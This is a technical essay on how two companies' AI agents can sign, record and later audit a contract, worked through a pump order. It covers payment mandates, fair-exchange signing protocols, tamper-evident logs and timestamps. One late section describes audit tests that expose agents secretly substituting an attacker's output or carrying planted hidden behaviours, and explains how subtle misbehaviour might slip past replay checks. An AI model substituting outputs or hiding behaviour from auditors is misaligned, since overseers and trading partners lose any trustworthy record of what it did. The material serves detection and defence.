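Developers can define new limits for open mandates by specifying a name, a set of fields and a rule for checking them. A "deliver by" limit would stop the agent from accepting a cart with a later delivery date. A supplier whose software didn't recognise the new limit would have to refuse the mandate, so both companies would need to adopt it first. The limit would apply only at checkout and would not cover what happened between then and the pumps' arrival.

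The protocol therefore has no standard way to express most of the entries in the pump record: the late discount, the evidence of delivery, and who may release the supplier. It can delay a payment to a chosen date, but it can't reduce a closed Payment Mandate from €18,000 to €17,280 if a lorry is late. The supplier would have to refund €720, or the parties would need new documents for the lower amount.

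AP2 also treats authority more narrowly. One user authorizes one shopping agent, and delegation between agents is out of scope, so AP2 doesn't cover a sub-agent with a €5,000 limit. The supplier signs the cart but provides no mandate showing that its sales agent was allowed to offer those terms. These omissions are reasonable for consumer purchases. Two companies could use AP2 to pay for the pumps, but they would need a separate record of the deal.

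### Contracts that both sides sign as a program

A *computable contract* includes the program that works out what each party owes. Liu and Green (2025), in *zk-agreements*, define one as

CLC = (T, L, D, E)

T is the legal text, L is the executable logic extracted from it, D is a model of the data, and E connects events in the world to the state of the contract. The translation uses the Accord Project, an open-source toolkit with one language for data models and another for logic. In a small example, Alice buys goods from Bob for $10 plus a $2 delivery fee. The data model lists the buyer, the seller and the two amounts. Once Alice accepts delivery, the program checks that both amounts are in the same currency, adds them and creates an obligation for Alice to pay Bob $12.

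The buyer and seller each sign a hash of the canonical form:

c = Hash(CLC), σ_buyer = Sign(*sk*_buyer, c), σ_seller = Sign(*sk*_seller, c)

A computable contract has an advantage over the pump record because both companies sign the same code for the discount. With the pump record, each company writes its own software, and one of them may count days by the clock despite what the record specifies.

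Liu and Green's system also keeps the contract's terms secret. The parties publish a hiding commitment, a hash that conceals the contract but fixes its content, on a blockchain, and lock up the price. Later, an evaluator feeds the measured facts into a trusted execution environment, the protected hardware region described earlier, which runs the contract's code and outputs a compliance ratio between 0 and 1. The seller receives that share of the price, and the buyer gets the rest back. For the late pumps, the ratio would be 0.96, so the supplier would get €17,280 and the manufacturer €720. On a laptop, the accompanying zero-knowledge proof took about 2.2 seconds to create and 0.26 seconds to check.

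These figures measure only the cryptography. They don't show whether the code matches the legal text, and the two companies will have signed both even if they conflict. Liu and Green treat the translation as a single compilation step, but their examples are short templates with clear conditions. A phrase such as "reasonable efforts" would be as hard to turn into code as into a commitment.

The proof does not establish the ratio by itself either. None of the listed proof steps recalculates it, so the companies have to trust the protected hardware for the calculation and the evaluator for the facts. If the evaluator falsely reported 1 March as the arrival date, the hardware would calculate correctly but use the wrong date. Liu and Green's main example, a rental deposit, also relies on a human to settle disputes. If the tenant disputes the landlord's report on the property, the money stays locked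 until an arbitrator signs a decision.

| | AP2 mandates | Pump record | Computable contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the parties sign | The supplier signs the cart; the buyer's side signs the mandates | The same set of fields | The same data and program |
| Late discount | Text in the cart at most | A formula that each company programs for itself | Code that both companies share |
| Changing it for a new deal | Easy for ordinary purchases | New entries in the same fields | New code if the terms are unusual |
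| State of development | Published specification with sample code | Illustration | Research design with a tested cryptographic part |

I would choose the record for the pump order, because the discount is one line of arithmetic and the companies can test their software on a few dates before they trade.

### One valid field, two readings

In all three formats, software can confirm that "delivered" contains a date, but not that both companies mean the same event by it. Reid and colleagues call this *semantic divergence* and give "authorised" as another example. In the pump deal, "authorised: yes" could mean that the manager approved the purchase, that the agent's grant covers the price, or that the bank has agreed to pay. A supplier that wrongly assumed the bank had agreed might ship the pumps too early.

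AP2's own documentation is unclear about units. The field for the highest payment amount takes whole cents, so 20000 means $200, yet the example next to the definition gives a maximum of 100.50. The field for a total budget specifies no unit, and its example, 1000.00, looks like dollars. If the manufacturer writes a budget of 2,000,000 and means cents, it intends to let its agent spend €20,000. A bank that reads the number as euros will still find the signature valid and let the agent spend €2 million.

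An attacker can also exploit a difference in meaning. Reid and colleagues cite the security organization OWASP for this risk. If the manufacturer's software paid on the "delivered" date, a dishonest supplier that noticed this could enter the dispatch date instead and get its money before the pumps arrived.

#### Shared vocabularies

Reid and colleagues suggest that the agreement between the organizations define terms such as "delivery", "place order" and "authorise payment". A shared platform can also enforce the format of messages, though they acknowledge that companies can still interpret the fields differently.

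Trade already has such vocabularies. Incoterms, the delivery terms published by the International Chamber of Commerce, distinguish goods handed to a carrier from goods that have arrived at a named place. A field that accepted only these terms would have exposed the supplier's assumption that 1 March was the dispatch date, if the supplier's programmers had read the definitions. The pump record includes the hash of the definitions so that neither side can change them afterwards.

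This works well for a few terms that come up in every order. It is much harder for terms specific to one deal, and for strangers who meet on the open web and have no agreement in which to define terms. A definition also binds the companies without correcting their software, so the supplier could sign the right definition and still run a program that adds two weeks for delivery.

#### Acknowledging the terms

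The structured acknowledgement of terms that Reid and colleagues propose can catch that kind of error, but only if the agents do more than repeat the terms. If both agents send back "deadline: 1 March", their messages match even if they understand the deadline differently. The acknowledgement is more useful if each side also works out how the terms apply in a few cases.

For example, each company could calculate the price if the pumps arrive on 11 March. The manufacturer's software would return €17,280. The supplier's software, which allows two weeks after dispatch, would count the pumps as early and return €18,000. The agents could then stop before either signed. A second case, with arrival at 18:00 on 8 March, would show whether both companies count calendar days.

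The answers should come from the software that will process the order, because a language model might calculate correctly from the text while the invoicing program does something else. Each side should also finish its calculation before it sees the other's, or an agent may copy the answer it receives. The cases test only situations someone thought of. They suit prices and dates but would help little with a term like "suitable for the site".

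Reid and colleagues also propose joint trials, in which several organizations run their agents together in a test environment. Companies that trade regularly could run a whole order, from offer to late delivery and invoice, to test their invoicing software as well as their agents. For disagreements that remain, Reid and colleagues want the agreement to specify an authoritative reading, so that a dispute doesn't stall with each company insisting that its own agent was right. The supply agreement for the pumps could do this in one sentence, by defining "delivered" as handed over at the manufacturer's loading bay, whatever either company's software assumes.

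## How do both organizations come to hold the same signed agreement?

Once the two agents agree on the text of the pump record, one of them has to sign first. Suppose the purchasing agent signs, sends the record to the supplier and hears nothing back. The supplier now has a signed order for 40 pumps at €450 each. It can countersign the order, ignore it, or show it to another customer as proof that somebody will pay €450. The manufacturer doesn't know whether to order pumps elsewhere, because it could end up with 80 if the supplier then countersigns.

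In the pump record, the supplier is in this position instead, because it signs first and the manufacturer has until 12 February to accept. Until then, the manufacturer can look for a lower price while still guaranteed the supplier's price of €450.

Two people signing a paper contract can sit at a table, sign at the same moment and swap copies (Mitchell, 2008, *Contract-Signing Protocols*). Over a network, one message always arrives before another, and either side can stop sending at any time. Computer scientists call this the problem of *fair exchange*. An exchange of signatures is *fair* if at the end either both sides hold the signed agreement or neither does. It is *timely* if neither side can make the other wait indefinitely. It should also provide *non-repudiation* of origin and receipt, so that each side can prove that the other signed and that its own signature arrived.

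In *Fair Exchange*, Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner distinguish strong fairness from weak fairness. Under strong fairness, the system itself guarantees a fair result. Under weak fairness, an honest party may lose out at first but has proof that it acted correctly, which it can show a court. They warn that a lawsuit is expensive and its outcome uncertain.

### Why two parties can't manage it alone

In 1980 Even and Yacobi proved that two parties who distrust each other can't guarantee a fair exchange without a trusted third party. The argument is short:

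1. Suppose some fixed sequence of messages always gives both sides the other's signature or gives it to neither.
2. A message reaches only one side, so one side must get its complete copy first. Say it is the manufacturer.
3. The manufacturer's agent stops sending at that moment. It has a signed agreement and the supplier doesn't.
4. The sequence was therefore not fair after all.

In *A Randomized Protocol for Signing Contracts* (1985), Even, Goldreich and Lempel state that the proof requires a single message to complete the signature, and that the recipient can't work out even one bit before that message arrives. Pagnia and Gärtner reached the same conclusion in a different way in 1999. As Mitchell explains, they related fair exchange to *consensus*, the task of getting several computers to agree on one value. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson had shown that computers can't guarantee consensus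 if messages may take arbitrarily long and even one machine may fail.

Faster networks and synchronized clocks don't remove the difficulty. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved that fair exchange remains impossible in a synchronous network, where delays have a known limit, unless everyone trusts the same process from the start.

Two companies can therefore bring in a third party, or settle for something slightly less than fairness.

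### A third party for every deal, or only for failures

With an *online* third party, both agents send their signatures to an intermediary, such as a marketplace operator, which checks that both signatures cover the same record and then forwards each to the other side. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) calls this foolproof but extremely costly, because the intermediary has to take part in every exchange. If the intermediary is offline, nobody can trade. The cost hardly matters for a few €18,000 orders a week on a marketplace that both companies already use, but it would matter for agents that make thousands of small deals an hour.

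An *optimistic* protocol calls on the third party only if something goes wrong. Early versions relied on time-outs. *Optimistic Fair Exchange of Digital Signatures*, by Asokan, Shoup and Waidner, explains that a long time-out leaves one side waiting, while a short one exposes the other to being cheated. In their protocol, either side can end the exchange fairly at any time by contacting the third party. Each agent first sends its signature in encrypted form, with a proof that the third party could decrypt it to a valid signature. If one side then disappears, the third party can decrypt that side's signature for the other.

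The same three researchers designed a simpler protocol for contracts, in which the third party issues a replacement contract instead. Shmatikov and Mitchell's *Analysis of a Fair Exchange Protocol* (2000) describes it in detail.

### The pump order, message by message

Suppose the supplier's sales agent starts the exchange and both companies trust the marketplace. Each agent picks a long random number, R_S for the supplier and R_M for the manufacturer, and keeps it secret for now.

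| Message | From | Content |
|---|---|---|
| m1 | Supplier | Sign(*sk*_S, both public keys ‖ marketplace ‖ pump record ‖ H(R_S)) |
| m2 | Manufacturer | Sign(*sk*_M, m1 ‖ H(R_M)) |
| m3 | Supplier | R_S |
| m4 | Manufacturer | R_M |

Each hash is a hiding commitment to the sender's secret number. When m3 arrives, the manufacturer's agent hashes R_S and compares the result with the hash in m1.

The finished contract consists of m1, m2 and both secret numbers, so a signature on the record isn't enough. If the marketplace has to step in, its signature over m1 and m2 also counts as a contract. The companies have to agree beforehand to accept both forms, perhaps in a clause of their supply agreement. An arbitrator who didn't know about that clause might well treat m1 as an offer and m2 as its acceptance.

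If the supplier sends the first message, m1, and gets no reply, it asks the marketplace to abort. If nobody has asked to complete the exchange, the marketplace marks it as aborted and signs an *abort token*, a promise not to issue a contract for it later. But if the manufacturer has already asked to complete it by sending m1 and m2 to the marketplace, the supplier receives a replacement contract instead. The supplier therefore has to accept that the deal may bind it as soon as it sends m1. The manufacturer has no abort request because it can ignore m1.

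Suppose the manufacturer sends the final message, the number R_M, but it never arrives. The manufacturer has the full contract, but the supplier is missing R_M. The supplier sends m1 and m2 to the marketplace, which finds no abort on file and signs the replacement contract. Both companies now hold a valid contract for the same 40 pumps. The result is the same if the manufacturer withholds R_M on purpose.

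The supplier has now revealed R_S, so it must ask the marketplace to complete the exchange rather than abort it. An abort would leave the supplier with a token and the manufacturer with a contract.

The supplier can obtain an abort token even after both sides have signed. Suppose all four messages arrive, and an hour later another customer offers the supplier €480 a pump. The supplier asks the marketplace to abort, and the marketplace signs an abort token because it has no record of the exchange. Shmatikov and Mitchell found this outcome with Murφ, a program that checks every state a small model of the protocol can reach. They don't count it as unfair, because both sides still have the contract. The token shows only that the marketplace won't issue a replacement contract, so an arbitrator must not treat it as proof that the deal fell through.

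#### Two attacks and a repair

Murφ also found two real weaknesses. In the first, the manufacturer prepares two versions of m2 with different secret numbers, sends one and keeps the other. When R_S arrives, the manufacturer combines it with the version it kept and stops replying. The supplier gets a replacement contract from the marketplace, but it doesn't match the manufacturer's. Both contracts contain the same pump record, but the protocol has no rule for enforcing two valid contracts from one exchange.

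The second weakness is that messages can be replayed. An eavesdropper records the supplier's messages from one order and sends them to the manufacturer again a month later. The manufacturer's agent answers with a fresh m2, receives the old R_S and concludes that the supplier has sold it another 40 pumps, though the supplier knows nothing about it. Shmatikov and Mitchell note that an expiry date in the contract may expose the replay, but they want the protocol to require one rather than leave it to its users. The dates in the pump record would expose the replay, as would its nonce if the manufacturer's software stores old nonces.

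Both attacks work because R_S isn't tied to a particular m2. The repair is to sign the last two messages and include the other side's hash:

m3 = Sign(*sk*_S, R_S ‖ H(R_M)), m4 = Sign(*sk*_M, R_M ‖ H(R_S))

With this change, Murφ found no further attacks, even when the attacker could read and intercept everything on the network. That isn't a proof, because the model covered only a few exchanges at once and allowed a dishonest party only two requests to the third party.

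The marketplace could also cheat, for instance by giving the supplier an abort token and the manufacturer a replacement contract. The supplier could prove this as soon as the manufacturer tried to enforce its contract, because the marketplace would have signed two contradictory documents.

### The side that waits gives something away

Even the repaired protocol leaves the supplier with an advantage. After m2 arrives, the supplier can either complete the deal by sending R_S or falsely tell the marketplace that the manufacturer never replied, and abort. While the manufacturer waits for m3, the supplier can offer the pumps to others at €480 before deciding whether to complete the deal or abort.

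Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues proved in *Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage* that every fair, timely and optimistic protocol has this flaw. In the pump exchange, the supplier can't get a contract without the manufacturer's help before m2 arrives, so timeliness requires that it have a way to back out. Once m2 arrives, the supplier can get a contract from the marketplace. It can also still back out, because the manufacturer is waiting and hasn't contacted the marketplace, so the supplier has both options while the manufacturer has neither.

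The advantage lasts only as long as the manufacturer waits. A person might give the supplier until the next morning, whereas a purchasing agent could contact the marketplace after five seconds. Five seconds is too short for a human salesperson to call another customer, but a sales agent already in ten other negotiations might have time to contact one. But a purchasing agent that never waits would involve the marketplace in every deal, which the protocol is meant to avoid.

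A protocol can at least stop the supplier from proving that it has the choice. In the exchange above, m2 carries the manufacturer's ordinary signature, which the supplier can show to anyone. Garay, Jakobsson and MacKenzie designed a *private contract signature*, which Mitchell describes. The supplier can check this signature but can't use it to convince another customer. If the exchange fails, the third party can convert it into an ordinary signature. This *abuse-free* signing would be useful to a manufacturer that doesn't want its price shared.

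### Signing a little at a time

The impossibility proof assumes that a signature arrives all at once. In *gradual exchange*, each side reveals its secrets one bit at a time, so neither is ever far ahead. In the protocol by Even and colleagues, each side has pairs of secrets, and the other side tries to learn both halves of any one pair. A technique called oblivious transfer first gives each side one half of every pair without the sender knowing which half. The two sides then take turns revealing the bits of their secrets. To keep the other side from completing a pair, a cheat has to falsify one half of every pair, and the other side has an even chance of already knowing each falsified half. With 20 pairs, the cheat would escape notice about once in a million attempts.

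If one side stops early, both have to find the remaining bits by trial and error. The side that stopped is at most one bit ahead, so the other needs about twice as long. This is roughly fair only if both have similar computers, which Even and colleagues explicitly assume. Suppose the supplier stops with 40 bits to find and the manufacturer has 41. With a computer that makes a billion guesses a second, the supplier would need up to 18 minutes and the manufacturer up to 37. If the supplier rents a thousand such computers, it needs about one second.

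*A Fair Protocol for Signing Contracts* avoids that assumption by having the two sides exchange partial commitments. Each signed message raises the probability that a judge would enforce the contract, perhaps by one percentage point. A side that stops early gains an advantage of about one step, however fast its computers are, and the two sides need the judge only if there is a dispute. The solution is elegant, but an interrupted exchange could leave a company with, for example, a 63% chance that its pump order is enforceable, which few purchasing managers would want to explain to their finance department.

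### Ledgers and chips as third parties

A program on a shared ledger can replace the marketplace. Both agents send it their signatures, and it records an agreement only if both arrive by a deadline. The companies have to treat only the ledger's entry as the agreement, so that one signature alone binds neither company. The agent that signs second can still wait until the last moment, which is a reason to set the deadline minutes away rather than days.

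Ledgers often charge for each entry. Earlier work on fair exchange ignored the cost of involving a third party, according to *Formalizing Cost Fairness for Two-Party Exchange Protocols using Game Theory* (2022). A supplier could run up the manufacturer's fees by repeatedly starting and abandoning exchanges, without breaking the fairness rule.

*Digital currency hardware wallets and the essence of money* (2022) describes another substitute for the third party, a tamper-resistant chip in the user's own device. Even if the chip follows its rules perfectly, its owner can cut it off from the network halfway through an exchange. Garbinato and Rickebusch show that fair exchange needs a further assumption even in a system with some trusted processes.

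### What expiry dates and receipts achieve

For an ordinary pump order, the companies could manage with three messages: a signed offer that expires, a signed acceptance and a signed receipt for the acceptance. The expiry date limits how long the supplier is bound by its offer while the manufacturer can still walk away. Pump prices rarely move much in two days, so the manufacturer's option to walk away is worth little. For copper or computer chips, that option could be worth a lot, so the offer should expire sooner.

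Under the pump record, the offer lapses unless the manufacturer "signs by" 17:00 on 12 February, but the manufacturer's own software writes the time of signing, so the manufacturer could backdate it. If the deadline depended on the time of arrival instead, the supplier could misreport that time, because, as Pagnia and colleagues observe, only the recipient knows when a message really arrived. It would be better to use the time when the acceptance reaches a mailbox or timestamp service that neither company controls.

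A receipt should include the hash of the message it acknowledges. As Even and colleagues note, a receipt for ordinary certified mail proves that something arrived but not what was in the envelope. If the receipt for the acceptance gets lost, the purchasing agent can send the same acceptance again. The nonce lets the supplier's software recognize the same order and resend the receipt.

A supplier that withholds the receipt on purpose is harder to deal with, because it could keep the acceptance, wait for a better offer and later claim that the acceptance never arrived. Schunter (2000) treats the exchange of a message for a receipt as another case of fair exchange, so the remedy is again a third party, such as a delivery service that signs its own record of the delivery. Without such a service, the three-message exchange gives the manufacturer weak fairness at best.

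### What the agent protocols specify

The identity and authorization drafts, such as AIMS and x401, define who may act, but not how two parties sign a contract. In the Agent Payments Protocol, the signed cart, closed mandates and Checkout Receipt correspond roughly to the offer, acceptance and receipt described above. However, the purchase flow has no counterpart to the abort and resolve requests, so if the Checkout Receipt never arrives, the purchasing agent can't tell whether the purchase went through. The agent also may not use the same open mandate to buy the pumps elsewhere until it has a signed rejection.

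The Payment Receipt partly fills this gap. The payment processor signs it only after the supplier has started the payment, so it is independent evidence that the supplier received the order. But business customers often pay by invoice weeks after delivery, and then no payment receipt exists on the day of the deal. The two companies would have to add the missing steps themselves, through their supply agreement or a marketplace. An agent that finds a supplier on the open web has neither. The most it can do is ask for a signed offer with a short expiry date and send its acceptance through an independent delivery service.

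## How can an auditor later establish what was agreed and done?

Suppose both companies hold the same signed pump record. A year later they are still arguing about the €720 and hire an auditor. The record gives a due date of 1 March, but the auditor also has to find out whether the companies later changed that date, when each agent signed, and when the pumps arrived. The auditor can't settle these points from the companies' own logs, because administrators on either side have had a year to edit them.

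Standard monitoring software has the same weakness. Zhou examined 10,796 traces of an Nvidia research assistant in OpenTelemetry, a widely used format for recording what software does. Anyone with access to the storage could change, delete or reorder the recorded steps without leaving evidence.

A *tamper-evident log* makes such edits detectable. Suppose the marketplace runs one, and the supply agreement requires everyone involved in an order to register a signed statement there about their own part. To keep the arithmetic simple, this log contains only statements about the pump order.

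| Entry | Date | Statement | Signed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 February | Offer of the pump record | Supplier's sales agent |
| 2 | 10 February | Acceptance of the same record | Purchasing agent |
| 3 | 10 February | Receipt for the acceptance | Supplier's sales agent |
| 4 | 9 March | 40 pumps collected from the supplier | Haulier |
| 5 | 11 March | Delivery receipt for 40 pumps | Haulier |
| 6 | 11 March | The same delivery receipt | Manufacturer's loading bay |
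| 7 | 12 March | Invoice for €18,000 | Supplier |
| 8 | 14 March | Reduction of €720, payment of €17,280 | Manufacturer |

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

In a *hash chain*, the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it:

h_i = H(entry_i ‖ h_(i−1))

If somebody changes entry 2, h_2 changes, and so does every hash up to h_8. Anyone who saved h_8 will notice. But the operator can recalculate the whole chain after an edit, and a chain with its last three entries cut off is still valid. The protection therefore depends on someone outside having saved a recent hash.

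A chain also makes it awkward to check a single entry. The auditor needs every entry after entry 5 to connect it to h_8, and in a marketplace's log, most of those would record other companies' dealings.

A *Merkle tree* avoids this. The operator hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the *root*, is left. The operator then signs the root.

```
                  root
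             /            \
          1–4              5–8
         /   \            /   \
      1–2     3–4      5–6     7–8
      / \     / \      / \     / \
     1   2   3   4    5   6   7   8
```

To prove that the haulier's delivery receipt is in the log, the operator supplies an *inclusion proof* of three hashes: 6, 7–8 and 1–4. The auditor hashes the receipt, combines the result with 6 to get 5–6, combines that with 7–8 to get 5–8, and combines that with 1–4. If the result equals the signed root, the receipt is in the log. Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

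Someone could deceive the auditor by presenting two joined hashes as an entry, since both are strings of bytes. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) prevents this by putting a 0 byte in front of every entry and a 1 byte in front of every pair of hashes before hashing.

A *consistency proof* shows that the operator has left the older entries alone, which an inclusion proof doesn't. Suppose the manufacturer saved the root on 10 March, when the log had four entries. That root is the hash labelled 1–4 above. Once the log has eight entries, the operator supplies the hash 5–8, and the manufacturer combines it with its saved hash. If the result isn't the new root, the operator has changed something in the first four entries. If the manufacturer had saved the root at six entries, the proof would contain three hashes. Hashes 1–4 and 5–6 rebuild the old root, and adding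 7–8 gives the new one. For a million entries, the proof needs at most 21 hashes.

### When the operator keeps two logs

A dishonest operator could keep two trees, one with an amendment that moves the deadline to 15 March and one without it, and show the first to the supplier and the second to the manufacturer. Each tree is internally consistent, so every proof succeeds. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a log can defeat their checks this way, and say that users must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party.

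The companies can catch a cheating operator by comparing the roots they received. If the operator signed two roots with different hashes for the same number of entries, those roots prove to anyone that it cheated. This works well for two companies that trade regularly, because they can include the latest root in their ordinary messages.

Strangers can rely on *witnesses*, independent organizations that sign the operator's roots. A witness signs a new root only after a consistency proof connects it to the last one the witness signed. Suppose the companies accept a root only if three of four witnesses have signed it. The operator then needs six signatures to get two conflicting roots accepted. If one witness is dishonest, it might sign both roots, but the three honest witnesses will sign only one each, so the operator gets at most five. If the companies required only two of three witnesses,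 the operator would need four signatures, which one dishonest witness and two honest ones could supply.

### Certificate Transparency and SCITT

Certificate Transparency has used public logs of this kind on the web for over a decade. It addresses the risk that a certificate authority, through error or a break-in, issues a certificate for a bank's website to a stranger. Authorities submit their certificates to logs, and each log returns a signed timestamp. Chrome and Safari refuse certificates without a timestamp. The bank watches the logs for certificates it didn't request.

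The bank can use the logs to find a bad certificate and have it revoked, although the logs don't stop anyone from issuing one. If a log has returned a signed timestamp and later can't produce an inclusion proof, the timestamp is evidence against the log. A manufacturer could similarly watch an order log for orders that carry its agents' signatures but that its agents never placed, and so discover a stolen key before the invoice arrived.

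Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, extend the idea to signed statements about any goods or software. The architecture is known as SCITT, and the IETF published it as a proposed standard in June 2026. To register a statement, the haulier's software sends it to a *transparency service*, which works through five steps:

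1. It authenticates the sender.
2. It verifies the signature on the statement.
3. It applies its registration policy, such as "accept only companies with a vetted certificate".
4. It adds the statement to the log.
5. It returns a receipt, which contains a signed inclusion proof.

Anyone with the service's public key can verify the receipt offline. The policy is also an entry in the log, so an auditor can repeat the checks under the rules that applied at the time.

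A SCITT statement has only one issuer, so for a contract with two signatures, each company registers its own statement about the pump record. Both enter the record's hash as the *subject*, a field that groups related statements. The haulier uses the same subject for the delivery receipt. The auditor can then collect all the statements about the order, even if the manufacturer calls the session "A31" and the supplier calls it "pumps-feb".

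The standard leaves open some choices that matter in a dispute. Services must offer inclusion proofs, but consistency proofs are optional, so companies that want witnesses have to choose a service that offers both. Birkholz and colleagues also allow a service to recover from a stolen signing key by rolling its log back to before the theft. Later entries disappear from the log, and the companies would have to register them again from their own copies.

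SCITT has no settled form for agents' records yet. According to the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, a list of the working group's documents, the reference interface was still with the editors in late November 2026. The page lists 39 related drafts, 15 of which have "agent" in their titles, including "A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts". These are proposals from outside the working group's programme. The latest version of another draft, on agent payments, is a notice that it has been discontinued.

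### Trusted timestamps

The date in a signed order is just text that the signer wrote. Suppose a thief copies the purchasing agent's key on 20 February, and the manufacturer revokes it at noon the next day. On 24 February the thief signs an order for another 40 pumps and dates it 18 February. The supplier checks the key's history, finds that the key was valid on 18 February, and has no technical reason to refuse the order.

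A *timestamp authority* closes this gap. The signer sends it the hash h of the signed order, and the authority adds the current time t and signs both:

Sign(*sk*_authority, h ‖ t)

The authority never sees the order. If the supplier accepts only signatures timestamped before the revocation, the thief's order fails, because the thief can't get a timestamp earlier than 24 February. Any order the thief gets timestamped before the revocation will still pass, so the manufacturer has to revoke quickly.

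Timestamps also protect the supplier. Without them, the manufacturer could disown its genuine order of 10 February by revoking the key and claiming that a thief had signed the order.

A SCITT service records when it added each statement to its log, so a log entry can also serve as a timestamp. For the acceptance in entry 2, the auditor can compare this time, which the purchasing agent didn't write, with the offer's expiry at 17:00 on 12 February. However, Birkholz and colleagues warn that the order of entries may not match the order in which people signed them. The supply agreement should therefore specify that the time of registration determines whether an acceptance met the deadline.

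A timestamp shows that a document existed by a certain time, but not that it was new. An agent can show that the document was new by including the log's latest root in the text it signs, because nobody could have known that root in advance.

### Recording the negotiation

So far the log contains only finished documents, but if the supplier claims that its agent never wrote the discount, the auditor may also want the messages that led to it. Zhou's *interaction ledger* records each message with its time, the identities of the sender and receiver, hashes of their certificates, and hashes of the input and output. It also records the model version, the random seed, the hash of the tool list and the hash of the previous record. Both agents sign each record.

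An entry takes up about 250 bytes, and verifying a chain of 100,000 records took 3.46 seconds. Zhou assumes that the prototype's single operator will not omit or reorder records. Zhou also claims that nobody can delete a record without detection, but a plain hash chain reveals a deletion only if a later record remains.

InterSAGE has no shared ledger. In Zou and colleagues' design, the kernel, which holds the agent's key, signs every action into the agent's own hash chain. This needs fewer resources, but the manufacturer runs both the agent and the kernel, so it could keep two chains. In either design, the companies could register the latest hash in the shared log every evening. A company could then no longer change that day's messages unnoticed.

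### Can the auditor re-run the model?

A signature on an offer shows which key signed it, not that the declared model wrote it. An intruder in the supplier's system could insert a text of their own and have the agent's software sign it. Zhou proposes a *replay check*:

1. The auditor obtains the recorded input and checks it against the hash in the ledger.
2. The auditor runs the same model version on it with the recorded seed and a temperature of zero.
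3. Software calculates the share of matching characters between the new output and the recorded one, as in Zhou's consistency tests.

The check passes if this share reaches a threshold. Across nine models, a threshold of 0.146 best separated honest re-runs from other models' answers. Zhou estimates that at most about 2% of answers from a different model pass. The same data imply that about 41% of honest re-runs fail, because even at temperature zero many models give different answers to the same prompt.

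One failed check therefore proves very little, but a series of checks is more informative. If these averages applied and the checks were independent, an honest agent would pass about six out of ten and an impostor almost none. An auditor who required at least three passes out of ten would clear about 99% of honest agents and fewer than 0.1% of impostors. This would help show which model an agent generally runs. But the auditor of the pump deal has only one disputed message to check, and on these averages an honest agent would fail that check 41% of the time.

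Zhou suggests thresholds of 0.98 for code and 0.10 for prose. Answers from two different models scored 0.114 on average, which is above the prose threshold, although Zhou describes it as well below. A substituted model with an average score would therefore pass the prose check. Since sales agents negotiate in prose, the check would be nearly worthless for their messages.

The results are better when the model is highly consistent or the substitute is very different. In a test with Claude models, an agent secretly returned an attacker's text instead of running its model, and the replay scored 0.00 against a threshold of 0.85. Zhou also planted hidden behaviours in three small open models. Ten test prompts exposed about 99% of the altered copies, although Zhou says subtler alterations might escape detection.

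Even a long run of passes leaves room for rare misbehaviour. If a substitute passes n randomly chosen checks, then with confidence 1 − α it differs from the declared model on at most this share of prompts:

ε = 1 − α^(1/n)

With 200 checks and 99% confidence, ε is 2.3%. A sales agent's misbehavior could easily fall within that share if it occurred only when someone asked about late delivery.

The auditor also needs the complete input. In Zhou's design, the sender signs a hash of its message, so a compromised receiver can't falsify it. But a real sales agent also reads the supplier's private instructions and price list, which the manufacturer never sees. The supplier could give the auditor altered instructions that make the model produce whatever output the supplier prefers. For the auditor to detect this, the ledger would need a hash of the original instructions, recorded on the day of the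 deal.

#### Closed and retired models

If the supplier's agent uses a closed model, only the provider can run that model. The auditor needs access to the exact version, and Zhou suggests that companies negotiate replay rights with the provider. A version name isn't enough if the provider can change the model behind it, because the auditor can't tell whether the provider changed the model or the supplier substituted a different one.

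Once the provider retires the model, nobody outside the provider can replay its runs. The companies can prepare by running some checks soon after each deal and logging the results, or by using an open model and keeping a copy of its weights. Hardware attestation from the day of the deal and a zero-knowledge proof of the model's entire calculation would also still be usable after the model is retired. Zhou reports that such a proof takes about 120 seconds per interaction in a system called BAID.

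### Auditing without opening the whole log

Neither company wants competitors to read its prices in a shared log. SCITT lets a statement contain a hash in place of the document, and the companies keep the document themselves. But a competitor could work out a short field from its plain hash by hashing every likely value and comparing the results, just as a payment company could guess the contents of an AP2 cart. There are only 10,001 prices in whole cents from €400 to €500, and a laptop can hash them all in well under a second.

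A *salt* is a long random value that the signer adds to the field before hashing:

f = H(salt ‖ field)

Without the salt, the competitor can no longer test its guesses. If each field of the pump record has its own salt and the agents sign the list of field hashes, they can disclose fields one at a time. To show the due date, the manufacturer hands over "1 March", the date's salt and the hashes of the other fields. The auditor recomputes the date's hash and verifies the signature on the whole list, while the price remains hidden. This *selective disclosure* lets a company choose what the auditor sees, so the auditor should decide which fields to ask for.

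With a zero-knowledge proof, an auditor could confirm that every logged order by the purchasing agent was below €20,000 without learning any prices. Zhou uses such a proof in replay checks to show that two hidden texts match closely enough. Creating it takes 174 milliseconds for about 1,000 characters. The proof doesn't show that the declared model produced the second text, so the auditor has to trust whoever ran the replay. It also convinces only the auditor it was made for, so it can't be used before an arbitrator who wasn't named in advance.

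Salts and proofs don't hide activity. Birkholz and colleagues warn that someone who compares the log with related systems may learn the order in which a company built, signed and uploaded things. A competitor with access to the pump log might similarly learn how often the manufacturer orders, and from whom.

#### Personal data

The delivery receipt may name the warehouse worker who signed it. European data protection law gives people a right to have their data erased in many circumstances, but removing an entry from the log breaks the log.

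The usual solution is to keep names out of the log. The log holds only a salted hash of the receipt, and the companies store the receipt and the salt elsewhere. Once they delete both, the remaining hash no longer reveals anything about the worker in practice. They have to delete every copy, including the haulier's, because the hash may still count as personal data as long as anyone holds the original or the salt.

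After the erasure, an auditor can no longer check what the receipt contained, so the companies should wait to erase it until the period for disputes has passed, if the law allows it. They should also take care with the signature, because the signer's identity is part of the SCITT statement itself. If the worker signs with a key for "loading bay 2" and the company keeps a separate list of who was on duty, it can delete the list without changing the log.

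### What a log can't show

A log preserves false statements just as it preserves true ones. Birkholz and colleagues note that registration proves only that the issuer produced the statement. If the loading bay and the haulier both sign for 40 pumps and the crates contain 38, the log will contain two valid signatures on the wrong number.

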